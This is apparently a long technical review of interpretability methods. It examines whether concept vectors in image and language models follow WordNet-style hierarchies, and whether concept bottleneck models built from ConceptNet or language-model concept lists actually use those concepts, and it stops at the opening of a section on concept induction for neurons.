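This doesn't show that the concept sets from Tětková and colleagues are bad. The 74% for detectors trained without the concept comes from one layer of a different network, with different pictures and fewer examples, so we can't subtract it from their 80–90%. They could have measured the equivalent figure themselves. They had 16,225 random pictures, so a detector that wrongly accepted 10% of them would have given them about 1,600 false positives, far more than the 200 pictures they usually train on. They also had pictures of 39 sub-concepts of fruit and a detector for each, so they could have run the "apple" detector on the pictures of pears and peaches without collecting anything new.

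## Testing whether a model's representations follow the graph

A user who builds "fruit" from a graph's sub-concepts assumes that the network also represents apples, pears and bananas as related. If it doesn't, the network may not use the category "fruit", and a single direction for it would mean little. Graph agreement is the degree to which concepts that are close in the knowledge graph are also close in a model's representations. Tětková and colleagues tested it and concluded that their results are "direct evidence of human-machine alignment", but the results support a narrower claim.

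### Three measures on sport, fruit and motor vehicle

The group took sport, fruit and motor vehicle, went two levels down in WordNet from each, and dropped every sub-concept with fewer than 50 examples. This left 47 kinds of sport, 23 of fruit and 31 of motor vehicle for text, and 43, 39 and 27 for images. It trained a CAV and a CAR for each main concept and each sub-concept, with at most 200 positive examples, and compared them in three ways:

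- **Cosine similarity.** The group averaged the cosine between CAVs over all pairs within a group, such as orange and apple or sport and football, and over all pairs from different groups, such as sport and orange.
- **Odd-one-out triplets.** It drew three sub-concepts, two from one group and one from another, and recorded which two had the most similar CAVs. A pair's score is the share of its triplets in which it was the closest pair.
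- **Acceptance.** It ran each main concept's detector on the examples of the sub-concepts and counted how many the detector accepted.

These are the results for the pretrained models, averaged over all layers:

| Measure and model | Sport | Fruit | Motor vehicle | Different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, RoBERTa (text) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Cosine, BERT (text) | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
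| Cosine, data2vec (images) | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Cosine, ViT (images) | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Triplets, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Triplets, BERT | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Triplets, data2vec | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Triplets, ViT | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.13 |

In all four models, two kinds of fruit have more similar CAVs than a fruit and a vehicle do, and the gap is far larger than the reported errors.

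On the acceptance measure, the CARs of the main concepts often accepted their sub-concepts' examples in later layers. The CAVs' results varied greatly from layer to layer, and the group infers that CAVs are more stable as directions than as classifiers. That makes sense, because a slightly wrong constant b can make a linear detector accept almost everything or almost nothing even when its direction is good. An acceptance rate also needs to be compared with the rate for unrelated images, since a "fruit" region that accepts 80% of apple pictures captures little about fruit if it also accepts 60% of minivan pictures.

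### What the triplet scores can show

The triplet scores look more impressive than the cosines, partly because of how the test works. Football, tennis and apple, for example, form three pairs, of which only football and tennis are related, and the test picks exactly one pair. A model with no relevant structure would therefore score 0.33 for both related and unrelated pairs.

The two scores are also tied together. Whenever the test picks the related pair, both unrelated pairs lose:

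```
average score of unrelated pairs  =  (1 − score of related pairs) / 2
```

For RoBERTa, the three related scores average 0.83, from which the formula gives 0.09 for unrelated pairs. If more of the related pairs come from the larger sport group, the related average falls and the formula gives 0.11. The reported figure, 0.10, lies between the two. The "around 90%" and "around 10%" figures are therefore a single finding, and the fair comparison for sport is 0.63 against a chance level of 0.33.

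A bigger limitation is the choice of groups. Sports, fruits and motor vehicles have very little in common, so a model could score perfectly just by telling them apart, without representing any hierarchy within each group. Suppose each fruit's CAV is the sum of a part that all fruits share and a part that is unrelated to any other fruit's. If the two parts are about equally long, any two fruits have a cosine of about 0.5, close to the figure for RoBERTa, and almost every triplet with a minivan comes out right. Yet lemon would be no closer to orange than to apple, although WordNet groups lemon and orange under citrus.

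To test the hierarchy itself, the group could have used the vectors it already had. It could have drawn all three members of a triplet from one main concept, for example lemon, orange and apple, and checked how often lemon and orange were the closest pair. The published averages can't be used for this test because they mix closely and distantly related concepts.

### Examples shared by parent and child

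The parent concept's examples also come partly from its children, and most of the "fruit" pictures are probably of apples. A "fruit" detector trained on them will classify apples as fruit whether or not the network represents fruit in general.

The paper does not say whether the group removed pictures that appeared in both the parent's training set and the child's test set, but the code is public, so readers can check. If nobody removed them, a sample of 200 from the 1,818 fruit pictures would include about one in nine of the apple pictures. For sport, which has 22,558 pictures, the share would be less than one in a hundred, so reused files are mainly a concern for fruit. Removing the duplicates would not solve the problem, however, because the detector would still have learned "fruit" from other pictures of apples.

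Leaving out one branch at a time would be better. A user could train the "fruit" detector on every kind of fruit except apples, then test it on apples. If the detector accepts apples much more often than it accepts minivans, it has learned something that carries over from one fruit to another.

This overlap matters much less for the cosines and triplets. In the sport group for text, 47 pairs join the main concept to a sub-concept and 1,081 join two sub-concepts, so the main concept appears in only about 4% of the pairs. The triplets leave it out. Some sub-concepts are parents of others, as citrus is of lemon, but these cases can account for only a small part of the average.

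### Why sport scored lower

Tětková and colleagues suggest that sport scored lower because it is a broader concept. Half of its first-level sub-concepts have several sub-concepts of their own, while fruit and motor vehicle each have only two or three that do.

This is plausible, but with only three main concepts, almost any difference between sport and the other two would fit the results. For example, sport is an activity, while fruits and vehicles are things, and a photograph of a sport mostly shows people, clothing and a place. The CAVs for sport also changed more than the others when the group drew new negative examples, and noise lowers the cosine similarity between vectors. We can roughly correct for this noise in RoBERTa by dividing each average cosine by the cosine between repeated CAVs of the main concept. This raises sport to 0.46, fruit to 0.64 and motor vehicle to 0.60, which narrows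 the gap a little but doesn't close it.

The group could have tested this explanation. If breadth is the cause, two sports on the same branch should be about as similar as two fruits, and only sports on different branches should be far apart. If sports on the same branch are also dissimilar, something other than breadth is involved.

### Measuring distance in a graph

To test more than whether two concepts belong to the same group, we need to measure how far apart they are in the graph. The simplest measure is the shortest path, which counts the edges between them, but it treats every edge as equally long. For example, a small hierarchy might divide organism into animal and plant, animal into bird and fish, and plant into flower and tree. Bird and fish are two edges apart, and so are animal and plant, though most people would say that animal and plant differ much more.

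Wu–Palmer similarity corrects for this by using depth, counted from 1 at the top of the tree:

```
similarity  =  2 × depth of the nearest shared ancestor / (depth of a + depth of b)
```

| Pair | Shortest path | Wu–Palmer similarity |
|---|---|---|
| bird and fish | 2 | 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67 |
| animal and plant | 2 | 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50 |
| bird and flower | 4 | 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33 |

*Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) uses this measure to filter out near-synonyms before studying word vectors. Its main test takes nine WordNet categories of ten words each and removes the part of every word's vector that lies along the category's vector. Words in the same category then lose more of their similarity to each other than words from different categories do. So the similarity between words in a category comes at least partly from a direction that belongs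 to that category.

With a distance for every pair, a user can calculate the rank correlation between graph distance and CAV similarity. The pairs aren't independent, because each of the 39 fruits appears in 38 of the 741 pairs. A safer test is to shuffle the fruit names in the graph many times and count how often a shuffled graph fits the CAV similarities as well as the real one.

Path length works fairly well in WordNet but is misleading in Wikidata. Editors describe some fields in far more detail than others, so a species can be many "parent taxon" links below "animal" while a kind of tool is only a few links below a very general class. One extra link can also create a shortcut between distant parts of the graph. For example, "foil" is under both "ornament" and "motif", so a program that follows links in any direction would get from "ornament" to "motif" in two steps, going down to "foil"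 and up again. Allowing only paths that go up to a shared ancestor and then down prevents this shortcut, but it doesn't help when an editor has linked an item directly to a very general class or when the path mixes "instance of" with "subclass of".

A low correlation with Wikidata distances could mean that the model organises concepts differently from the graph, or just that the distances are a poor measure of how related the concepts are. WordNet distances would be a sensible choice for concepts that WordNet includes.

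### WordNet hierarchies in a language model's vocabulary

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) tested many more concepts and predicted what shape a hierarchy should have. They studied Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, two language models that predict the next token (a word or part of one). Each model has a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, called an unembedding vector. The model turns the text so far into another vector, and a token becomes more probable as the dot product of that vector and the token's unembedding vector rises.

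Suppose we push the text's vector towards "animal". Animal words should become more likely, but "dog" should not gain on "sparrow", because we asked for animals and not for mammals. The ratio of the two probabilities changes by this factor, where α is the size of the push:

```
change in P(dog) / P(sparrow)  =  exp( α × animal · (dog − sparrow) )
```

The factor is 1 only if "dog" and "sparrow" have the same dot product with "animal". The researchers prove that if the model has such ideal vectors, the difference between a child and its parent must be perpendicular to the parent. A small example with three numbers shows the arrangement:

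```
animal = (1, 0, 0)      mammal = (1, 1, 0)      bird = (1, 0, 1)

mammal − animal = (0, 1, 0)        perpendicular to animal
bird − mammal   = (0, −1, 1)       perpendicular to animal
```

Each child concept's vector keeps the parent's component and adds a new one. The cosine similarity is 0.71 between animal and mammal, which are one step apart in the graph, and 0.5 between mammal and bird, which are two steps apart, so similarity falls as the path gets longer. Representations with this structure would form a full hierarchy rather than just a set of clusters.

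To test this, Park and colleagues defined each concept by all the words below it in WordNet. "Mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", and all of these also count as "animal". They kept the concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. After rescaling the word vectors to vary equally in every direction, they estimated each concept's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest. If the theory is right, a held-out word that belongs to the concept should score about 1 and a random word about 0. This held on average for most of the noun concepts. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words no longer scored near 1.

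Conference slides by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), also titled *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, show the cosines between concept vectors beside the shortest-path distances in WordNet. The two patterns are meant to match, except in the shuffled version. The slides don't give a correlation coefficient, so readers have to judge the match by eye.

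The held-out words are good evidence that the concepts exist in the model. The perpendicular differences are weaker evidence, because the animal words include all the mammal words. If a concept's vector were the average of its words' vectors, "animal" would be a weighted average of its children. The differences between the children and the parent would then average to zero, with the same weights, and so would their dot products with the parent. This would happen for any set of words, even a meaningless one. Individual differences could still point towards or away from the parent, but in a space with 2,048 dimensions they would often be close to perpendicular anyway. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than the average, so this argument applies to their results only approximately.

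The essay *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports a similar worry from experiments on an earlier version of the paper. In those experiments, the same perpendicular pattern appeared practically everywhere, including where it should not. Comparing each child with a random parent, as one later paper does, does not settle this, because two unrelated vectors of equal length give a cosine of about −0.71 between the difference and the "parent". True parents will therefore look special next to random ones even if the pattern comes entirely from the nesting of the word lists. A better control would put random words into small groups, merge those groups into larger ones, and run the same test on them.

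### Co-occurrence as an explanation

Even if the hierarchy is real, a model need not have learned it as a hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Their measure compares how often two words occur together, P(i, j), with how often they would if they were independent:

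```
M(i, j)  =  ( P(i, j) − P(i)P(j) )  /  ( ½ × ( P(i, j) + P(i)P(j) ) )
```

On average, M falls roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. For one set of words, the fitted curve is M = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance), which corresponds to these values:

| Steps apart in WordNet | M | Co-occurrence compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 80% more often |
| 2 | 0.17 | 18% more often |
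| 3 | 0.05 | 5% more often |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1% more often |

Word2vec, an older method, gives each word a vector that depends only on such counts. Nava and Wyart prove that if M depends only on distance in a regular tree, the main directions of variation among these vectors separate large branches before small ones. For example, among the seven words organism, animal, plant, bird, fish, flower and tree, the direction that separates the animal words from the plant words has a variation of 2.71 under the fitted curve, while the one that separates bird from fish has 1.80. The larger split comes first because it involves more words, and the words on each side co-occur with one another.

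They then sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each starting word, and compared the main directions in real vectors with the predicted ones. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than the same vectors with their labels shuffled. They also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and tested the child-minus-parent differences. These were nearly perpendicular to the parents, as in Gemma, so a model can show that pattern without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

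The artificial vectors contain the WordNet tree because the curve takes distances in that tree as its input. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, but not that a language model learned the geometry this way. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns this geometry. They also left out ambiguous words. The curve describes averages, and individual pairs can differ from it a lot.

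The same explanation could account for much of the result from Tětková and colleagues. Wikipedia sentences about football and rugby both mention clubs, matches and leagues, so the detectors for the two sports could be similar because both respond to that vocabulary. Pictures may work the same way, since different fruits often appear in bowls, on market stalls and on trees. To help measure this effect for text, a user could repeat the triplet test with baseline detectors trained on word counts instead of a network's activations. If fruits still scored 0.9, the score would reflect the example sentences at least as much as the network.

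### Finding a parent from its child

Unembedding vectors are fixed, so they can't show what a model does with a concept while it processes a sentence. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied activations in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their data covered locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms, and included multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth".

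For a prompt like "Osaka is part of", they approximated the model's own computation from the child ("Osaka") to the parent ("Japan") by a linear map. They made a separate map for each level of each hierarchy, and ran the maps backwards to get a vector for every parent. They then made two tests:

1. For a new child, which parent's vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation?
2. If they subtract the vector for the true parent and add another parent's, does the model now consider the other parent more likely? For "Paris", for example, they might replace France with Germany.

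These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column is for a linear SVM, the type of detector behind most CAVs:

| Domain | Correct parent, linear map | Correct parent, SVM | Successful replacements, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% |
| Persons | 89% | 63% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% |

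This design avoids the overlap between parent and child examples because the researchers tested on branches they had left out of training. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The SVM did worse even though its training data had to include some of the test examples. A weak result with ordinary CAVs may therefore understate how much of a hierarchy a model represents.

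The replacements are the most useful part for explanation because they show that the information can change the model's output. A map from one domain often still picked the right parent when applied to another, but replacements worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Qwen3 14B often had low replacement success rates despite fairly high accuracy. In these cases, the hierarchy can be read from the activations, but the directions used to read it have little effect on the answer.

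Some placements are correct at one level of the hierarchy but wrong at another. Llama's vectors placed the Chinese city of Leping correctly in Eastern Asia but wrongly in India. They placed "dolphin" correctly among the cetaceans but put it under fish instead of mammals.

Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the model could already identify correctly in a multiple-choice question, so the scores show how a model stores those hierarchical relations, not how much of a graph it has learned. The prompts also asked for the parent directly, so the model had to use it, which is not the case for a classifier that sorts emotions or photographs.

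### Comparing vision models with people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) directly compared image networks with people in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They showed people three pictures at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and recorded the majority answer. Their dataset, *Levels*, has three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show three broadly different categories, fine triplets show three things from the same category, and class-boundary triplets test whether the viewer can tell where one category ends and another begins.

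The table shows how often networks gave the majority answer, when guessing would give 33%:

| Triplets | Standard networks | Agreement between people | Networks after fine-tuning on human-like judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | 89% | up to 93% |

Standard networks did well at the boundaries between classes but poorly on the relations between broad categories. A ViT-B classifier, the same type and size as the ViT that Tětková and colleagues tested, scored lowest on coarse triplets, at 36%. It placed lizards closer to some plants and fruits than to other animals because of their texture, colour or background.

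The triplet scores of around 0.9 for fruits and vehicles in the ViT do not necessarily contradict this result, because the two tests measure different things. In the study by Tětková and colleagues, two of the three concepts always belong together, which resembles a class-boundary question more than a coarse one. Each CAV also summarises up to 200 pictures, so an odd background in one of them matters little. A network can separate fruits from vehicles and still not represent well whether a lizard is more like a dog or a leaf. The upper levels of a hierarchy should help with that kind of question.

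Muttenthaler and colleagues also adjusted one network to imitate a small set of human judgements, used it to label many more triplets of ImageNet pictures, and fine-tuned the other networks on those labels. On coarse triplets, the fine-tuned networks then matched the majority human answer more often than people agreed with each other. This is possible because the majority answer varies less than any one person's. In the networks' representations, pictures from the same broad category moved closer together and those from different ones moved apart. The fine-tuned networks were also better at classifying from a single example per class in 32 of 40 comparisons. So a standard image network lacks some of the structure that people use, and adding it seems to be useful.

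### What agreement with a graph means

The evidence from Tětková and colleagues shows that their models separate three very different groups of concepts. Examples of many kinds of fruit therefore probably have something in common in the network's representations, so a detector for "fruit" is worth training. The evidence for finer structure within these groups comes from language models and mostly from other methods.

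Agreement with the graph does not show that a network uses the concept for its task. RoBERTa scored 0.92 on the fruit triplets before fine-tuning for emotion recognition and 0.93 after. The network still grouped fruits together, although they presumably have little to do with emotions.

The graph is also a questionable stand-in for how people see concepts. WordNet and Wikidata arrange many of the same concepts differently, so no model could agree perfectly with both. A graph also yields the same answer every time, whereas people in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues agreed with each other only 62% of the time on coarse triplets. For many purposes, people group things by where they find them or how they use them, and a network that places lemons near teacups may reflect this.

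Separating the effect of a hierarchy from that of co-occurrence requires pairs of concepts that are close in the hierarchy but rarely appear together, or the reverse. Dogs and wolves are close in WordNet, while dogs and leashes are far apart but often appear together. If a model's vector for "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "leash" in most such cases, co-occurrence alone is a poor explanation. None of these studies makes that comparison, although *Levels* comes close by using pictures that look alike but belong to different categories.

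Graph agreement already has a more modest use as a check on the examples. Suppose a user collecting kinds of fruit matched "date" to the calendar day by mistake. The CAV for "date" would probably be unlike those for fig, plum and pear, so it would stand out in a table of cosines. An outlier can also be a correct entry with too few pictures, or a fruit the network really treats differently, so she should look at the pictures before removing it.

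## Using concept names instead of examples

Training a detector for "apple" takes a few hundred pictures, while getting the word "apple" from a knowledge graph takes almost no effort. Models trained on matched images and text can turn that word into a vector, so some methods need only a list of names from the graph and no example pictures.

### How a name becomes a vector

The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. After training, the vector for the text "stripes" should have a higher cosine similarity with images of stripes than with other images. This text vector can then replace a CAV trained on examples.

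This works directly only for a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder. A fruit-bowl network trained separately has its own activation space, in which CLIP's vector for "apple" does not represent apples. The user would have to use CLIP to score a set of pictures for "apple", then train a detector for her network on those scores. She would need pictures again, but nobody would have to label them.

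### Concept bottleneck models

Most work with concept names uses a concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. It might give a photograph a high score for "whiskers" and a low one for "wings", and predict "cat". Early versions learned to score concepts from training pictures in which people had labelled every concept.

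A TCAV score describes the original network, whereas a bottleneck replaces the last part of the network with a new classifier, and its weights explain that classifier. The original network may have relied on other features, even where both give the same answer.

### From ConceptNet to a classifier

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to add a bottleneck to a network that someone has already trained. With names from ConceptNet, the procedure has five steps:

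1. Look up each class name in ConceptNet and collect the terms linked to it by HasA, IsA, PartOf, HasProperty or MadeOf. "Cat" leads to "whiskers" and "sharp claws", and "truck" to "bumper".
2. Filter the terms. Duplicates should go, and so should the class names themselves, since a "cat" score would explain nothing about the class "cat". Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, who rebuilt the method with a fixed number of concepts, kept the terms with the highest edge weights in ConceptNet.
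3. Turn each term into a vector c with CLIP's text encoder.
4. Project the picture's activation a onto each vector to get the concept scores.
5. Train a linear layer to predict the class from the scores, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.

```
concept score  =  (a · c) / ‖c‖²
class score    =  sum over concepts of (weight × concept score)  +  constant
penalty        =  λ / (concepts × classes)  ×  ( α × sum of |weights|  +  (1 − α) × sum of weights² )
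```

The absolute values in the penalty are what produce the zeros. They leave each class with fewer concepts to read through.

These were the results in 2022, with an early version of CLIP as the original model. The CIFAR columns give accuracy, and COCO-Stuff, a test on 20 kinds of object that often appear with others, gives mean average precision:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
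| Original model | 0.888 | 0.701 | 0.770 |
| Bottleneck, concepts from labelled pictures | 0.777 | 0.520 | 0.741 |
| Bottleneck, ConceptNet names | 0.833 | 0.600 | 0.755 |
| ConceptNet names plus a direct connection | 0.874 | 0.691 | 0.769 |

Concept names appear to work better than examples here, but the two lists contained different concepts. The labelled pictures covered the same 170 Broden concepts for every task, while ConceptNet supplied 206, 527 and 822 terms chosen to suit the classes. The model in the bottom row adds a second linear layer that takes the activation itself as input. This recovers most of the lost accuracy by letting part of the decision bypass the concepts, and the concept weights don't explain that part.

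Newer image encoders have raised all these figures. In *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) report 97.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.2% on CIFAR-100 for a post-hoc bottleneck, compared with 97.9% and 87.3% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. The gap is much larger on CUB-200, which covers 200 bird species, with 56.2% for the bottleneck and 85.5% for the linear classifier.

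### Asking a language model for the list

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) takes its list of concepts from GPT-3 instead of a graph. It also learns a projection from another network's activations to the concepts, so that network doesn't have to be part of CLIP.

Later work uses the same method. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) asks GPT-4 for the most important features for recognising each class and for "the things most commonly seen around" it. It then removes concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name, or not strongly present in any of the pictures. The second question is meant to collect surroundings, so "road" could enter the list for "car" as a separate concept. That is better than having roads hidden inside the "car" vector, provided the "road" score measures roads.

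Language-model lists have the general weaknesses already described, but they cover classes on which ConceptNet has little. Wang and Paschke compared the two kinds of list, with the same number of concepts in each, and added a list of random English phrases:

| Data | Concepts | Random phrases | ConceptNet | Language model | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 91.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
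| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 71.1% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 202 | 79.2% | none | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 400 | 52.2% | none | 65.1% | 71.7% |

The paper gives no ConceptNet result for actions or birds, presumably because ConceptNet holds too few facts about them. Where both lists exist, neither is consistently better. More troublingly, random phrases did almost as well as either list on everyday objects.

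### Why random names work

Information leakage means that the concept scores carry information about the class that their names don't express. A small example shows how it happens. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and the original class score is 5a + b. We give the bottleneck two irrelevant concepts, "tax law" with the vector (1, 1) and "record" with the vector (1, −1), and leave out the scaling:

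```
"tax law" score  =  a + b
"record" score   =  a − b

3 × "tax law"  +  2 × "record"  =  3(a + b) + 2(a − b)  =  5a + b
```

The bottleneck reproduces the original class score for every input, and its weights suggest that the class depends mainly on tax law.

In general, it is enough to have as many random concepts as the activation has numbers. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that far fewer can be enough if the activations vary in only a few independent ways, as those of real networks seem to. In Wang and Paschke's experiments, the activations had 512 numbers, but 64 random phrases gave 90% on CIFAR-10.

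In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained bottlenecks on 100 ImageNet classes, using either random strings of letters or words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law as concept names. Both kinds reached over 85% accuracy. The researchers point out that two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the training can ignore what the concepts mean. The accuracy of a linear bottleneck is therefore not evidence that its concept list is good, and this also applies to the 2022 results for ConceptNet.

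Their remedy is to add a non-linear step to the part that computes the concept scores, and to train that part to match an image-text model's scores. This reduces leakage a good deal but does not stop it. Using random strings as concepts then lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The full model's accuracy was 85% with relevant concepts, so it was presumably still about 60% with meaningless ones, compared with 1% for guessing.

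Wang and Paschke instead arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. With this setup, random phrases gave 76.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while relevant concepts gave 91.6%. They built the tree by clustering CLIP's image vectors, and they argue that a ready-made hierarchy such as WordNet can mislead because related things don't always look alike.

A stronger penalty, which leaves fewer concepts per class, also limits leakage. Wang and Paschke trained the models in their table without such a penalty, so a sparse bottleneck should depend more on its concept list than those models do.

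### Whether the scores match the names

Even without leakage, a score labelled "black wing" may not measure black wings. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested this on two datasets in which people had labelled the attributes of every picture: CUB, with 312 attributes of birds, and SUN, with 102 attributes of scenes. They scored each attribute once by CLIP's similarity to its name and once with a detector trained on the labelled pictures. They then built sparse bottlenecks on both kinds of score. "Precision" here is the share of the concepts a model marks as active in a picture that are really there:

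| | Concept names | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for attributes, birds | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| AUC for attributes, scenes | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Class accuracy, birds | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Precision of active concepts, birds | 20% | 53% |
| Class accuracy, scenes | 56.5% | 52.2% |
| Precision of active concepts, scenes | 13% | 33% |

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so CLIP could barely use the names of bird attributes to identify which pictures show them. The bottleneck still recognised the birds just as well, so a user who looked only at class accuracy would not have noticed the problem. A larger version of CLIP did no better on the attributes (AUC of 0.57 for birds).

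The post-hoc method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues had a precision of 11% on the same bird attributes. Panousis and Marcos show two example birds, which have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes. If those counts are typical, choosing attributes at random would be right about 9% of the time. Panousis and Marcos caution that Yuksekgonul and colleagues intended the method for larger and less restricted lists of concepts, so the test may not suit it.

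This comparison somewhat favours the examples, because the labelled pictures came from the same dataset as the test pictures. Examples collected from Wikimedia Commons would not have that advantage. For the names, the comparison used versions of CLIP from 2021. Panousis and Marcos leave newer multimodal language models, which may recognise a black wing more reliably, to later work.

### Lists based on collected knowledge

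A language model can invent features that a class doesn't have, or omit important ones. To reduce both problems, Zhong and colleagues collected descriptions of each class from reference and specialist websites, then told GPT-3.5 to write the concepts from those descriptions.

They tested the new lists with CLIP unchanged. For each picture they took the concepts with the highest scores and asked GPT-4o whether each was relevant to the picture:

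| Pictures | Relevant, ordinary list | Relevant, list from collected knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 21% | 38% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 32% | 36% |
| Textures (DTD) | 51% | 67% |
| Skin diseases (SKIN-40) | 10% | 41% |

The gain is largest for skin diseases, about which GPT-3.5 probably knew least. But the judge was a language model, and nobody counted how many concepts were invented or missing. The sources were ordinary text, so the experiment also doesn't show that facts from a knowledge graph would help as much.

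Zhong and colleagues' full method raises relevance on CIFAR-10 to 90% by training the model to give high scores to the concepts listed for a picture's class. Without that part of the training, relevance falls to 10% while accuracy barely changes (98.4% against 98.5%). The 90% needs careful interpretation because the training treats every listed concept as present in every picture of the class. A model could therefore recognise a bird first and then raise the score for "white belly" even when the photograph shows only its back.

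### Using the graph to make a name clearer

CLIP gives the word "apple" one vector, which has to serve for both the fruit and the company's products. A graph entry holds more than the word, and a user can add some of it to the text:

```
name only:            "apple"
name and parent:      "apple, a kind of fruit"
name and relation:    "made of lead"   (MadeOf edge)
```

The last line helps with ConceptNet's ambiguous nodes. A term that comes from a MadeOf edge must be a material, so "lead" there means the metal, but a program that passes on only the word loses this information. Wikidata's short descriptions can disambiguate other concepts.

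"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, reports that adding a phrase such as "a type of pet" to class names improved the model's recognition of breeds. This is some evidence that adding a graph's parent terms or descriptions to concept names could improve concept scores, but none of the bottleneck studies described here tests it. The extra words could also do harm, since "apple, a kind of fruit" may move the vector towards fruit in general and raise the apple score for pears.

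A user can check both possibilities with pictures from Commons. She compares the scores each wording gives to apples, the company's products and pears, and keeps the wording that best separates apples from the other two.

### Names or examples

Concept names are useful for a first search through many candidates. A user can score 500 ConceptNet terms in minutes, including concepts with few pictures on Wikimedia Commons. But the results depend on how the image-text model represents each word, and the user has no example pictures to check for mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that consistent errors do more damage than random ones, which partly cancel out. For example, if the model always scores "sky" and "clouds" together, more pictures won't separate them.

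Examples take more work, and they fail in a different way, when they look unlike the classifier's own inputs. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from earlier theory:

```
concept error on the classifier's inputs  ≤  concept error on the examples

+ ½ × difference between the two sets of pictures

+ terms for sample size and for the best possible detector
```

Rather than compare the two sets by eye, the user can estimate their difference by training a simple classifier to tell them apart.

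How well concept names work also depends on the field. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends using labelled concepts for medical data where they exist. Another option is an image-text model trained on images from the field. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses one trained on medical images to score concepts in chest X-rays.

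Tapli and colleagues offer a quick way to test a whole list of concepts before any training. For each picture, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts and use entropy to measure how evenly the scores are spread. A good list should give low entropy, with a few concepts scoring well above the rest. For ImageNet pictures, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. For birds, the values were 4.31 and 4.55. This much smaller gap fits CLIP's trouble with bird attributes, although the test used a different image-text model.

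For most purposes it makes sense to combine names and examples. The user can screen the graph's terms by name, pick the few that matter to her conclusion, and collect 50 pictures of each, along with 50 of its sibling concepts. That is too few to train a stable detector but enough to check whether the name's score distinguishes the concept from its siblings. If it doesn't, she needs a clearer wording or a detector trained on examples. If she reports the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model, she should also report its accuracy with the same number of random phrases in place of the concept names.

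## Finding a graph concept for a given neuron

So far, the user has started with a concept and looked for it in the network. She may instead start with a neuron that is very active for some photographs and inactive for others, and want to know what the first group has in common. She can't train a detector, because she doesn't yet have a concept to train it for. But a program can search a knowledge graph for a description that fits the photographs with high activations but not the ones with low activations.

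### How concept induction works

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) find a graph concept for a given neuron using concept induction, a logical search method first developed for web data. They object to hand-picked lists of concepts because people tend to pick what they expect to find, and to labels from a language model because the model is itself a black box.

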